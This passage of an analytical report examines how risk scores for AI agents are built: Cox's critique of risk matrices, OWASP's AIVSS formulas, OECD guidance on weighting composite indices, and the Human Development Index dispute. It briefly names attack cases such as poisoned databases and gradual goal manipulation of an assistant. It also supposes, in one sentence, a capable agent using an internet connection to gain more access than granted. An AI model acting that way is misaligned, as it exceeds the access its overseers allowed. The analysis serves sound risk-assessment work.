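A table can pass the relabelling test and still rank risks wrongly. A risk matrix is a table that assigns a priority, such as low, medium or high, to each combination of how often something happens and how bad it is. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 percent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give a higher rating to the smaller risk.

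Krisper retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a risk matrix from an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as frequent. The matrix rates the first leak a medium risk because a single ounce is negligible, and the second a high risk because ten pounds is at least marginal. But the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. The matrix gets the order wrong because "frequent" covers both five times an hour and once a week, even though it contains no faulty arithmetic.

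Matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, and a matrix rates a hazard low if both are below 0.5 and medium if only one is. Suppose also that the two always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, and its expected harm is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. One with a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 is rated medium, but its expected harm is only 0.035. Every hazard rated medium has a lower expected harm than every hazard rated low, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

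AI agents could follow a similar pattern if companies give the most autonomy to the agents that can do the least damage. Anthropic's health-checking and chemical-handling agents fit this pattern, although the company chose them as extreme examples. A table of autonomy against potential damage would then contain many agents that are high on one and low on the other, and these are the hardest to rank correctly.

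Cox also proposed conditions that a matrix should meet. Every risk in the top class should be larger than every risk in the bottom class, and a small change in frequency or severity should not move a risk directly between those two classes. Cells with the same rating should represent roughly similar risks. For a matrix with three equal steps on each axis and three ratings, Krisper reports that only one arrangement meets all these conditions. It has one high cell in the corner, three medium cells next to it, and five low cells along the edges.

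These findings have led to different recommendations. Krisper would drop risk matrices and estimate frequency and damage directly, as ranges or probability distributions. Cox advises using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgments embedded in them. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, defends matrices as a way to keep a workshop on track and get people talking, which can be more useful than the rating itself. That defence is reasonable for a meeting, where someone can object to an odd result, but much weaker when a tier automatically determines which controls an agent gets.

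### OWASP's warning about its own scores

OWASP's AIVSS scores run from 0 to 10, with one decimal place. Version 0.8 warns against averaging them because "averaging ordinal values produces a number that has no meaningful interpretation." It also tells users to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent, because both are in the critical band, which starts at 9.0. Only differences that cross a band boundary should affect priorities.

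But each score already contains a sum of ordinal ratings. An assessor rates ten characteristics of the agent, such as its autonomy, tools and memory, as absent (0), partial (0.5) or full (1). AIVSS adds the ten ratings and uses the total to raise the CVSS severity of the flaw. For autonomy, "partial" means the agent acts without approval only in non-critical or sandboxed settings, and "full" means it acts without approval in production or critical systems. These definitions give no reason to count partial autonomy as half of full autonomy.

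OWASP's own worked examples show how much this matters. The table below repeats its calculation for four of them with different values for a partial rating:

| Example | Partial = 0.25 | Partial = 0.5 (OWASP) | Partial = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious message that disrupts a chain of agents | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Extortion with a deepfaked identity | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| False data that makes an agent shut down a city's water | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
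| Poisoned database that makes a PR agent leak data | 8.5 | 8.9 | 9.2 |

If a partial rating counts as 0.25, the first two examples swap places. Following OWASP's advice to look only at the bands hides this swap, because both examples stay critical. But the number chosen for a partial rating can also change the band. The water shutdown drops out of the critical band at 0.25, and the PR agent enters it at 0.75.

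OWASP is also working with partners on a version of SSVC, which uses decision trees. A tree can branch on whether an agent can act in production without approval, and then on which tools it has, without assigning a number to "partial". OWASP intends the SSVC version to complement the scores, not replace them.

### What would justify adding levels

Stevens thought that banning averages of ordinal data would probably serve no good purpose. Psychologists used ordinal scales widely and effectively, and such averages often lead to useful results. The error in an average depends on how unequal the steps between levels are.

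A simple model shows why sums often rank profiles correctly even when steps are unequal. Waymo is one step above Claude on autonomy and one on efficacy, but one step below on generality. If each step had a random size between zero and some common maximum, with all sizes equally likely, the generality step would outweigh the other two in one case out of six. Waymo is a total of five steps above ChatGPT-3.5 across three dimensions and one step below it on generality, so the generality step would outweigh the other five in only one case out of 720. Unequal steps therefore rarely change the order when one profile is far ahead overall. This result assumes that steps on all dimensions are of similar size on average, but it explains why a crude sum can be a decent first filter and still be unreliable when profiles have similar totals.

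To rely on this defence, a company would have to show that its sum predicts an outcome the company cares about, such as incidents per 10,000 runs under the same controls. If the sum does predict that outcome, the theory of scales is no reason to discard it. No agent-risk score appears to have passed such a test yet, so the defence rests on experience in other fields.

Another approach is to tie the levels to measured quantities. For goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest comparing how long a plan a system can reliably carry out with what people need for the same task. Time is a ratio scale, so eight hours is twice as long as four. For the impact part of efficacy, they mention empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. They would call an agent's impact constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive from 0.67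 to 1.

Task length and empowerment both need more work before they could support a score. Task length depends on which tasks one chooses and what success rate counts as reliable. Empowerment, an agent's influence over its own future inputs, is hard to calculate outside small, well-defined environments and is not the same as the power to harm people. Autonomy might be measured by how long an agent works before a person steps in, though that also depends on the user. Generality is harder still to measure, because the number of domains a system has mastered depends on how one divides them.

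Adding measured quantities can also mislead, because the ranking can depend on the units. Suppose one agent can handle eight-hour tasks and has an empowerment of 0.3, while another can handle four-hour tasks and has an empowerment of 0.9. With task length in hours, the totals are 8.3 and 4.9, so the first agent scores higher. With task length in eight-hour working days, the totals are 1.3 and 1.4, so the second scores higher. Someone still has to decide how much empowerment should count as much as one hour of task length. Risk also may not rise in proportion to task length.

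Rankings can also yield an interval scale without any direct measurement. Early critics of psychological measurement concluded that it could never be scientifically sound because the models used in physics did not fit. *Representational Measurement Theory*, a handbook chapter, calls that conclusion incorrect and describes other foundations developed since 1950. One of the results, conjoint measurement, starts from judgments about whole combinations, such as whether an agent with autonomy 3 and generality 3 is riskier than one with autonomy 4 and generality 2. If reviewers consider the two equally risky, the step from 3 to 4 on autonomy adds as much risk as the step from 2 to 3 on generality. With enough such comparisons, reviewers can work out the size of every step.

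Assigning numbers to the levels and adding them is legitimate only if reviewers' risk judgments are consistent with addition, which one can test. One condition is independence. If reviewers think higher autonomy makes an agent riskier at one level of efficacy, they must think so at every other level. Another condition is double cancellation. Suppose reviewers judge autonomy 2 with efficacy 3 to be at least as risky as autonomy 3 with efficacy 2, and autonomy 3 with efficacy 4 to be at least as risky as autonomy 4 with efficacy 3. They must then judge autonomy 2 with efficacy 4 to be at least as risky as autonomy 4 with efficacy 2. If they don't, no numbers assigned to the levels can produce sums that match their judgments.

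Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy table fails the independence condition because the environment makes no difference for agents that only observe, but does for all others. The full table therefore doesn't fit a sum, although the nine entries below the first row do. Autonomy may violate the condition too, since acting without supervision probably matters little if an agent can't affect anything. With only six levels per dimension, the comparisons usually narrow the size of each step to a range, and an exact interval scale requires much finer gradations. Even a perfect result would measure how risky the reviewers believe the agents to be, so it would include their mistakes.

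Item response models use test results instead of judgments. In the simplest one, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, the probability that a system passes a task depends only on the difference between its ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

A system with an ability of 2 passes a task with a difficulty of 1 about 73 percent of the time, and a system with an ability of 5 passes a task with a difficulty of 4 just as often. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by about 2.7, so equal differences mean the same thing along the whole scale. Wright says in *S. S. Stevens Revisited* that Rasch insisted on such linear measures because it is almost impossible to think quantitatively without them.

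The model fits the data only if tasks that are harder for one system are also harder for the others. That might hold for goal complexity, if many systems attempted many tasks that all required planning. It would not hold for generality. A Waymo car can drive through a city but can't translate a sentence, while ChatGPT-3.5 can translate the sentence but can't drive, so the two tasks have no common order of difficulty. The model also suits autonomy poorly, because autonomy depends partly on what the developer or user permits, which a test of ability doesn't measure. Where the model does fit, it gives an interval scale for one dimension at a time, so someone still has to choose how much weight to give a unit of goal complexity relative to a unit of any other dimension.

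## Choosing weights and testing whether the ranking depends on them

Even if each dimension of an agency profile has a defensible numerical scale, so that adding levels makes sense, someone has to decide how much one level of autonomy counts relative to one level of generality. Reasonable choices can produce different rankings. People who build country indices have worked on this problem for decades, and the standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

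Five of the guide's ten steps matter here: defining what the index should measure, selecting indicators, putting them on a common scale, weighting and combining them, and testing how much the result depends on those choices. The OECD regards weights as value judgments, whatever technique produces them.

### Putting the levels on a common scale

The definition should determine which indicators are included. The OECD gives the example of an innovation index that combines research spending, an input, with the number of new products, an output. If the index is meant to measure innovation performance, only the output belongs in it. An agency score that rated an agent's tools alongside its efficacy would have a similar flaw, because an agent's efficacy depends partly on its tools.

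Putting indicators on a common scale is called normalisation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade all four dimensions from 0 to 5, so this step may look unnecessary, but many index builders would still rescale the levels to the range they observe. The usual method, min-max, gives the lowest system a 0 and the highest a 1:

normalised level = (level − lowest level) / (highest level − lowest level)

Among the four example systems, autonomy ranges from 2 to 4, efficacy from 1 to 4 and generality from 1 to 3. After normalisation, one level of autonomy or generality is therefore worth 1/2, and one level of efficacy is worth 1/3. The normalised levels add up to 3.5 for the Waymo car and 3.17 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

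The ranking changes if a company adds a passive monitoring tool to the comparison, with a 0 for autonomy and efficacy, a 2 for goal complexity and a 1 for generality. The ranges for autonomy and efficacy widen, so one level of either is worth only 1/4. Waymo and Claude now tie at 3.5, although neither system has changed. Standardising (subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation) has the same weakness, because both figures depend on which systems are in the comparison. Fixed end points avoid the problem. If the company divides every level by 5, adding a system can't change the order of the existing ones.

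### What a weight means

A weighted sum multiplies each level by a weight and adds the results:

score = w_A × autonomy + w_E × efficacy + w_C × goal complexity + w_G × generality

The weights are zero or more and add up to 1. If autonomy has a weight of 0.4 and generality 0.2, one level of autonomy makes up for two levels of generality. The weights set only this exchange rate. They don't show that autonomy is twice as important, because they depend on the units. If we regraded generality from 0 to 10 by counting half-levels, its weight relative to autonomy would have to halve to keep the same ranking, even though generality would matter just as much.

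Equal weights are a choice too, since they treat a point on any dimension as worth the same as a point on any other. Most composite indices use them, according to the OECD, which warns that they can disguise a lack of evidence or agreement. Their effect also depends on how the designer divides up the dimensions. If a company splits efficacy, one of four dimensions, into tools, permissions and physical reach, and gives the resulting six items equal weight, efficacy's share of the total weight rises from a quarter to a half.

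Overlapping criteria can have the same effect as splitting a dimension. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise both autonomy and goal complexity. An upgrade that raised each by one level would add two points to a simple sum. That may be right if people check the agent's work less often and its plans also become harder to evaluate, since these are separate risks. But it would be double counting if the grader had inferred both levels from the same test of long tasks.

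A correlation alone can't show whether two indicators measure the same thing or different things. In a 2003 index of how ready firms were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. One could treat them as measures of a single fact or of two stages in adopting the technology. The OECD advises considering what the indicators mean as well as the statistics.

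### Stated weight and actual influence

*Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) measures each variable's actual influence on an index as the fraction by which the variance of the scores would fall, on average, if that variable were held fixed. When the relationship between the variable and the score is linear, this fraction is the square of their correlation.

Their example is a dean who rates faculty members on publications, teaching and administration, with a weight of one third each. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications have an influence of 0.78 and the other two have 0.016 each. The dean could fix this by standardising the variables. But if teaching and administration then have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, their influence is 0.66 each and publications' is only 0.23.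 A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, even though the formula weights them equally.

In published indices, a component's weight can differ from its influence on the scores. In the 2008 Times Higher Education university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a weight of 20 percent but only about 9 percent of the total influence. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its five components the same weight, but holding one of them fixed would have removed about two thirds of the variation in the scores, while holding the other fixed would have removed less than a tenth.

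The same calculation for the four example systems, with equal weights, gives the following:

| Dimension | Weight | Influence on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 25% | 0.27 |
| Efficacy | 25% | 0.96 |
| Goal complexity | 25% | 0.98 |
| Generality | 25% | 0.30 |

Efficacy and goal complexity are strongly correlated across these systems (0.94), so they dominate the score. Autonomy and generality tend to move in opposite directions, so they partly cancel out. Four systems are far too few to show how the dimensions correlate in general, but a company could check the correlations across all its agents.

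Changing the weights often can't make each variable's influence on an index match its stated importance. Paruolo and colleagues looked for weights that would do this in five indices that use weighted sums. In four of them, at least one weight would have had to be negative. If an agency score gave autonomy a negative weight, more autonomy would lower the score.

A dimension's influence on the ranking also should not necessarily match its stated weight. If all of a company's agents score 3 for autonomy, autonomy has no influence on their ranking. Dropping it from the formula would still be a mistake, because the next agent might score 5. Measuring influence helps explain what drives a ranking, but a designer who adjusted the weights to equalise influence would have to change them whenever the set of agents changed.

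### Ways of getting weights

The choice of weighting method can change a ranking. The OECD ranked 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight indicators, using five sets of weights. University enrolment in science and engineering, for example, had a weight of 13 percent under equal weighting and 25 percent when the weights came from pairwise comparisons. Finland came first, or tied for first, every time, but South Korea ranged from second to sixth and Norway from fifth to sixteenth.

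In expert budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the dimensions, and each dimension's weight is the average number of points it receives. The method is quick and easy to explain, and the OECD considers it suitable for up to 10 or 12 indicators. The OECD also warns that experts may give points to whatever seems most urgent. After a run of incidents with unsupervised agents, for example, autonomy might get more points than its long-term contribution to risk justifies.

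Averaging a panel's weights can also hide disagreement about the ranking. Suppose half a panel gives 10 points each to autonomy and efficacy, 20 to goal complexity and 60 to generality. The other half gives 40, 40, 20 and 0. The first group's weights put Claude above Waymo, and the second group's reverse the order. The average weights are 25, 25, 20 and 30, which put Waymo first.

The OECD recommends choosing experts who know the whole subject to set the weights, so biodiversity experts rather than ornithologists should weight a biodiversity index. For the broadest questions, such as how to weigh the economy against the environment, it suggests treating ordinary voters as the experts. A legislature that wrote weights into a statute on AI agents would be making a political choice of this kind.

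In pairwise comparison, usually done with the analytic hierarchy process, experts judge which of two dimensions matters more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. If an expert considers efficacy twice as important as autonomy, and autonomy three times as important as generality, efficacy should be six times as important as generality. The weights are then 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the expert instead says that efficacy is only twice as important as generality, the answers conflict. The inconsistency ratio measures the size of such conflicts. Here it is about 0.12, slightly above the usual limit of 0.1.

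Experts can answer consistently even when the question is poorly defined. "How much more important is autonomy than generality?" has no clear meaning unless the levels are specified, because going from 0 to 1 on autonomy may matter much less than going from 4 to 5. It is better to ask how many levels of generality would make up for one level of autonomy, or to have experts compare whole profiles and work out the weights from their answers. Market researchers use the second method, called conjoint analysis, to infer what customers value.

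Statistical methods derive weights from the data. Principal component analysis finds the combination of dimensions that captures the most variation between systems. For the four example systems, weights based on the first such combination are about 12 percent for autonomy, 38 for efficacy, 39 for goal complexity and 11 for generality. Efficacy and goal complexity, the two dimensions that overlap most, get more than three quarters of the weight. The OECD lists this as a weakness, since the method minimises the contribution of indicators that don't move with the others. A regulator might particularly want to notice an agent that is unusual in being highly autonomous but otherwise limited.

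Another statistical method, "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that make it look best, so no government can complain that its weights are unfair. If developers could do this with a risk score, each would put all the weight on its system's lowest level. Waymo would score 2, its lowest level, because it only drives. A cautious regulator could instead choose the weights that make each system look worst, which would score it at its highest level.

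In principle, regression on outcomes is the most attractive way to choose weights. An analyst records each agent's levels and the harm it causes, then finds the weights that best predict the harm. Each weight would have a clear meaning, such as the number of extra incidents per 10,000 runs for each additional level of autonomy. But the missing records of safe runs and the uneven controls described earlier would distort the weights.

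Overlap between dimensions also makes their weights harder to estimate. If efficacy and goal complexity had a correlation of 0.94 across a large dataset, a regression on both would need about nine times as many records to estimate each weight as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. The combined prediction might be good even if the individual weights were unreliable. That would be acceptable for ranking similar agents, but not for deciding whether to limit an agent's tools or its planning.

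### The Human Development Index

The best-known dispute over weights concerns the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. It combines life expectancy, education and income per person, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, sets out the formulas used before and after a change in 2010:

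old HDI = (life + education + income) / 3

new HDI = (life × education × income)^(1/3)

The UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean in its Human Development Index with a geometric mean so that a high level on one dimension could no longer fully make up for a low level on another. A country with 0.9 for life expectancy, 0.9 for education and 0.3 for income scores 0.70 under the arithmetic mean, the same as a country with 0.7 on all three. Under the geometric mean, the first country scores 0.62 and the second still scores 0.70.

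Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's HDI constant if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, $5.51 in Liberia, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that cut life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year but raised annual income by 52 cents per person would therefore have increased the country's HDI. The HDI's new formula lowered the value of an extra year of life in all but eight of the 169 countries.

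These figures arise because a geometric mean responds to proportional changes. If a country scores 0.01 for income and 0.4 for life expectancy, raising income to 0.011 is a 10 percent increase, which more than makes up for a 7.5 percent fall in life expectancy, from 0.4 to 0.37. With an arithmetic mean, the same rise in income would make up for a fall of only 0.001. The UNDP gave all three dimensions equal weight, but how much of one dimension made up for a loss in another varied enormously from country to country.

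Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the office that produces the HDI, defended the change in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. Rodríguez argued that the trade-offs should not be read as the value of a life, because the index measures people's capabilities and not their welfare, and that the large differences show only that extra income adds little to capabilities in rich countries. The change also had little effect on Africa's relative position. Its average HDI was 62.3 percent of the world's under the new formula and 64.1 percent under the old.

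Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, pointed out a tension in this defence. The UNDP had changed the formula because it thought one dimension could substitute too easily for another, and substitution is a matter of trade-offs. Ravallion agreed that the old formula was flawed but preferred an alternative by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which also limits substitution.

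*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* (Zambrano, 2017) found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index (HDI), but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. Anand calls Ravallion's criticism compelling. The UNDP kept the geometric mean, and the HDI still used it in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2025).

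Ravallion has the stronger argument about trade-offs. Calling the HDI a measure of capabilities changes what the 51 cents means, but the index still rises if a country makes that exchange. Rodríguez's figures show that a formula can contain strange trade-offs without changing the overall picture much. Strange trade-offs matter more in a score that people use to make decisions than in a league table. If a company lowers an agent's risk score by giving up one level of efficacy for two more levels of autonomy, the formula's trade-off has directly shaped the product.

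The HDI also shows why a designer should check both trade-offs and influence. In the 2009 version, the weights of the four indicators ranged from 11 to 33 percent, but Paruolo and colleagues found that all four had roughly equal influence, about 0.8 each. Countries that did well on one indicator tended to do well on the others, so the weights were "little more than cosmetic". In the 2010 version, the three dimensions had equal weights and almost equal influence, from 0.84 to 0.90. Influence matched the weights better in this version than in any other index they examined, yet its trade-offs valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at 51 cents.

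### Testing the ranking of the four systems

A designer who can't justify one set of weights can try many and see how the results change. The OECD distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the results vary, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies the choices that cause the variation.

Waymo leads Claude by one level on both autonomy and efficacy but trails by one on generality, so the difference between their scores is:

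Claude − Waymo = w_G − w_A − w_E

Claude outranks Waymo exactly when the weight on generality exceeds the weights on autonomy and efficacy together. If every set of weights is equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time. The weight on goal complexity doesn't affect the comparison, and the other three weights divide the remainder like a stick broken at two random points, with generality's share as the left-hand piece. That piece is longer than the other two together only if both breaks fall in the right half, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

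Similar calculations show that ChatGPT-3.5 outranks Waymo for one set of weights in 18, and AlphaGo outranks ChatGPT-3.5 for one in 12. The other three pairs never change order, because one system dominates the other. Together, these results give the chance of each rank:

| System | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 75% | 19% | 6% | – | 1–3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 25% | 75% | – | – | 1–2 |
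| ChatGPT-3.5 | – | 6% | 86% | 8% | 2–4 |
| AlphaGo | – | – | 8% | 92% | 3–4 |

A company could publish each system's most common rank with the range beside it, such as "Waymo: 1 (1–3)". With more systems to rank, it could draw several thousand random sets of weights and count how often each system gets each rank.

The percentages depend on what "equally likely" means, and they are not probabilities that a ranking is correct. If one draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each dimension and rescales the four numbers to add up to 1, Claude comes first only one time in six. Sets of weights that almost completely ignore a dimension are hard to defend. If every dimension must have at least 10 percent of the weight, and the remaining sets are equally likely, Claude comes first about 14 percent of the time. With a minimum of 20 percent, it never does. A company that can agree on a 20 percent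 minimum can put Waymo first without agreeing on exact weights.

The levels in a profile can be uncertain too. Suppose a grader thinks Waymo is equally likely to deserve a 2 or a 3 for generality. With a 3, Waymo would outrank Claude whenever autonomy or efficacy had any weight, so Claude's overall chance of coming first falls from 25 to 12.5 percent. The measure of influence that Paruolo and colleagues use can show which uncertainty matters more. Settling the weights would remove about 43 percent of the variation in whether Claude comes first, and settling Waymo's level would remove about 14 percent. The rest depends on both together. In this case, the next meeting would be better spent on the weights.

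The same test works for tiers. In the scheme for financial institutions described earlier, a score of 2.5 makes a set of controls mandatory, and each institution chooses its own weights. The trading agent in that scheme has a 3 for autonomy, a 2 for blast radius and a 3 for the rate of policy change. If it gets a 2 for reversibility, its score is 2 plus the weights on autonomy and policy change, so it reaches the threshold only if those two have at least half the total weight, as they do in half of all possible sets of weights. If it gets a 3 for reversibility, it reaches the threshold in seven eighths of them. Two banks could therefore run the same agent, grade it identically and reach opposite conclusions about whether the controls apply.

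Outsiders can run these tests only if the designer publishes the levels and the formula, and they also need the weights to check the score itself. Satta Chiris and Mishra's worked example doesn't meet this condition, so readers can't tell whether its score of 58, just below the cut-off for referring the action to a human, would stay below it if the weights changed slightly.

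## Adding or multiplying autonomy, capability and access

Besides weighting the factors, the designer of a risk score has to decide whether to add or multiply them. The right choice depends on how harm occurs. Many agent-risk scores use some form of three factors: autonomy, capability (how well the system performs its tasks) and access (which data and tools it can reach). Suppose each has a value from 0 to 1, where 0 means none, and that the values can meaningfully be added and multiplied.

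### Three formulas and their assumptions

With a for autonomy, c for capability and x for access, the main options are:

| Formula | Calculation | What it assumes about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (a + c + x) / 3 | each factor contributes separately |
| Product | a × c × x | harm requires all three, and each scales the others |
| Any one suffices | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − c)(1 − x) | any of the three can cause harm without the others |

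If a company averages an agent's scores for autonomy, capability and access, extra access raises the overall score by the same amount whether or not someone approves each of the agent's actions. If the company multiplies them, extra access raises the overall score most for capable agents that nobody supervises, and not at all for an agent that scores zero for autonomy.

The third formula comes from probability. If three independent causes could each produce an accident, with probabilities a, c and x, the chance that none of them does is (1 − a)(1 − c)(1 − x). Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. Under this formula, extra access adds little to the score of an agent that already scores very high on autonomy or capability.

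The choice can reverse a ranking. System P is highly autonomous and capable but has little access (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), while system Q is in the middle on all three (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The table also shows what happens when a security team halves each system's access:

| Formula | P | P with half the access | Q | Q with half the access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.633 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Product | 0.081 | 0.041 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
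| Any one suffices | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.875 | 0.813 |

The mean ranks P above Q, but the product reverses the order. Halving access always halves the product, but it lowers P's mean by less than 3 percent and hardly changes P's score under the third formula. A team that used the mean might therefore conclude that restricting P's access was not worth the effort.

The right ranking depends on what an access score of 0.1 means. If P runs in a sealed test environment, it can do little with its autonomy and capability, so multiplying reflects its risk better than adding. If P has one connection to the internet, a capable agent might use it to gain more access, and 0.1 could soon be too low.

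Multiplying also requires a scale with a true zero. If an assessor graded the same factors from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, P would score 1.9 × 1.9 × 1.1 = 3.97 and Q would score 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.38, so P would move ahead of Q. On a scale that starts at 1, no factor can reduce the product to zero, so the formula no longer treats every factor as necessary.

Sometimes multiplying factors is correct by definition, without any assumption about the world. Lassiter and Bent describe a measure by Rabanser and colleagues that multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks, and the severity of those violations averages 0.75, its risk is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. This equals the average severity over all 100 tasks, because the second factor covers only the tasks with a violation. Autonomy, capability and access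 are not defined so that each covers only the cases picked out by the one before, so multiplying them has to be justified by evidence.

### Why averages and products don't mix

A company that multiplies factors has to do it for each agent before taking any average. Suppose half of its agents have 0.9 on all three factors and the other half have 0.1. Each factor averages 0.5, and the product of the averages is 0.125. But the agents' own products are 0.729 and 0.001, which average 0.365, almost three times as much. With two factors, the gap is their covariance, which is positive when they tend to be high together:

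average of (a × x) = (average a) × (average x) + covariance of a and x

The error goes the other way if the company gives autonomy mainly to agents with little access. If half the agents score 0.9 for autonomy and 0.1 for access, and the other half score the reverse, the product of the averages is 0.25, but each agent's product is only 0.09. The same error can occur with a single agent that works unsupervised in a test environment but needs approval in production. Adding the scores avoids this problem because the average of the sums always equals the sum of the averages.

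### OWASP's formula for AI agents

OWASP calls agentic capabilities a "force multiplier" for technical flaws, which suggests a product. Version 0.8 of AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS base score, from 0 to 10, and adds an uplift for the agent's characteristics:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of the agent's ratings on the ten characteristics, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 by default, and 0.5 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

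In one of OWASP's worked cases, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The base score is only 2.1 and the assistant has no tools, but its factor sum is 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. Adding this to the base score gives 7.1, which is in the High band (7.0 to 8.9).

Before mitigation, this is the any-one-suffices formula. Let b be the base score divided by 10, and let g be the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Then:

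score / 10 = b + (1 − b)g = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − g)

For the assistant, b is 0.21 and g is 0.6305, so the score is 1 − 0.79 × 0.3695 = 0.708. Either a severe flaw or high agency can produce a high score, even when the other is almost absent.

If agency really multiplied the severity of a flaw, it would add the most points to the worst flaws. In OWASP's examples it adds the fewest. Three of the ten have the same factor sum:

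| Flaw | Base | Factor sum | Uplift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised software library takes over the host computer | 9.3 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 9.7 |
| Several agents fail to keep proper logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Attacker gradually changes an assistant's goal | 2.1 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 7.1 |

This is partly because the scale ends at 10, which leaves little room above 9.3. But the formula also doesn't match OWASP's own explanation of how agency makes flaws worse. OWASP's example is a flaw that exposes a database, first in a passive reporting tool and then in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor. The agent's ability to send email matters because the flaw exposes something worth sending, which fits multiplication.

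The formula also affects the advice that comes with the score. When most of a score is uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent and warns that patching the flaw alone "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". This is true of the score, since reducing the assistant's base score to zero would lower the total only from 7.1 to 6.3, while removing all its agentic characteristics would lower it to 2.1. But a patch that stopped attackers from changing the assistant's goal would end that attack, however agentic the assistant was. The advice makes more sense when a patch blocks only one of many ways to manipulate an agent, but then the score describes the agent's general exposure rather than the particular flaw.

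A designer could multiply the uplift by b, which would keep the base score as a minimum and still make the effect of agency depend on the flaw. The compromised library would still score 9.7, while the logging failure would fall to 6.9 and the assistant to 3.1.

### The average inside the uplift

The uplift sums the ten characteristics. For example, two agents could have the same flaw, with a base score of 5.0, the default threat multiplier and no mitigation. The first agent acts in production without approval and controls powerful tools, such as cloud services and databases, but has none of the other eight characteristics. Its score is 5 + 5 × 0.2 × 0.97 = 5.97, or 6.0 after rounding, which is Medium. The second has all ten characteristics to a partial degree, so its autonomy and tools are both restricted. Its score is 5 + 5 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 7.43, or 7.4 after rounding, which is High.

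Multiplying autonomy by tools would reverse that order, giving the first agent 1 and the second 0.25. There is some reason for OWASP's order, because an agent without memory, unpredictability or a natural-language interface is close to ordinary automation. But even if the first agent had any two of the missing characteristics in full, it would score only 6.9, just inside the Medium band. OWASP lists autonomy, tools and natural language as the characteristics that matter most when an attacker misuses an agent's tools, yet its formula weights all ten characteristics equally for every kind of flaw.

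Some characteristics also count twice. When assessors set the CVSS base score, OWASP tells them to include every system a compromised agent could reach through its tools or other agents. The ratings for tools and interaction with other agents then raise the score again. The any-one-suffices formula treats its two parts as independent causes, but here they partly measure the same thing.

Mitigation is the only factor that multiplies the whole score. Strong mitigation caps the score at 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, so no flaw can be rated High or Critical, however severe it is. Partial mitigation caps it at 8.3, which rules out Critical. An assessor's judgment about the safeguards can therefore matter more than all ten agentic characteristics. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work.

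### What changed when OWASP stopped averaging

In version 0.5, from 2025, OWASP averaged the flaw and the agent:

score = (base + factor sum) / 2 × threat multiplier

OWASP weighted the flaw and the agent equally because it considered them equally important. The two agents with a base score of 5.0 would have scored 3.4 (Low) and 4.9 (Medium), so the agent with full autonomy and powerful tools would still have ranked second.

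Comparing the published scores of the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because OWASP also changed its ratings and replaced one of the ten characteristics, goal-driven planning, with reliance on natural language. The middle columns of this table separate the two effects by putting each version's ratings into the other version's formula:

| Flaw | Version 0.5 | Old ratings, new formula | New ratings, old formula | Version 0.8 |
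|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker misuses an agent's tools | 8.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| False data makes an agent shut down a city's water | 5.8 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 9.2 |
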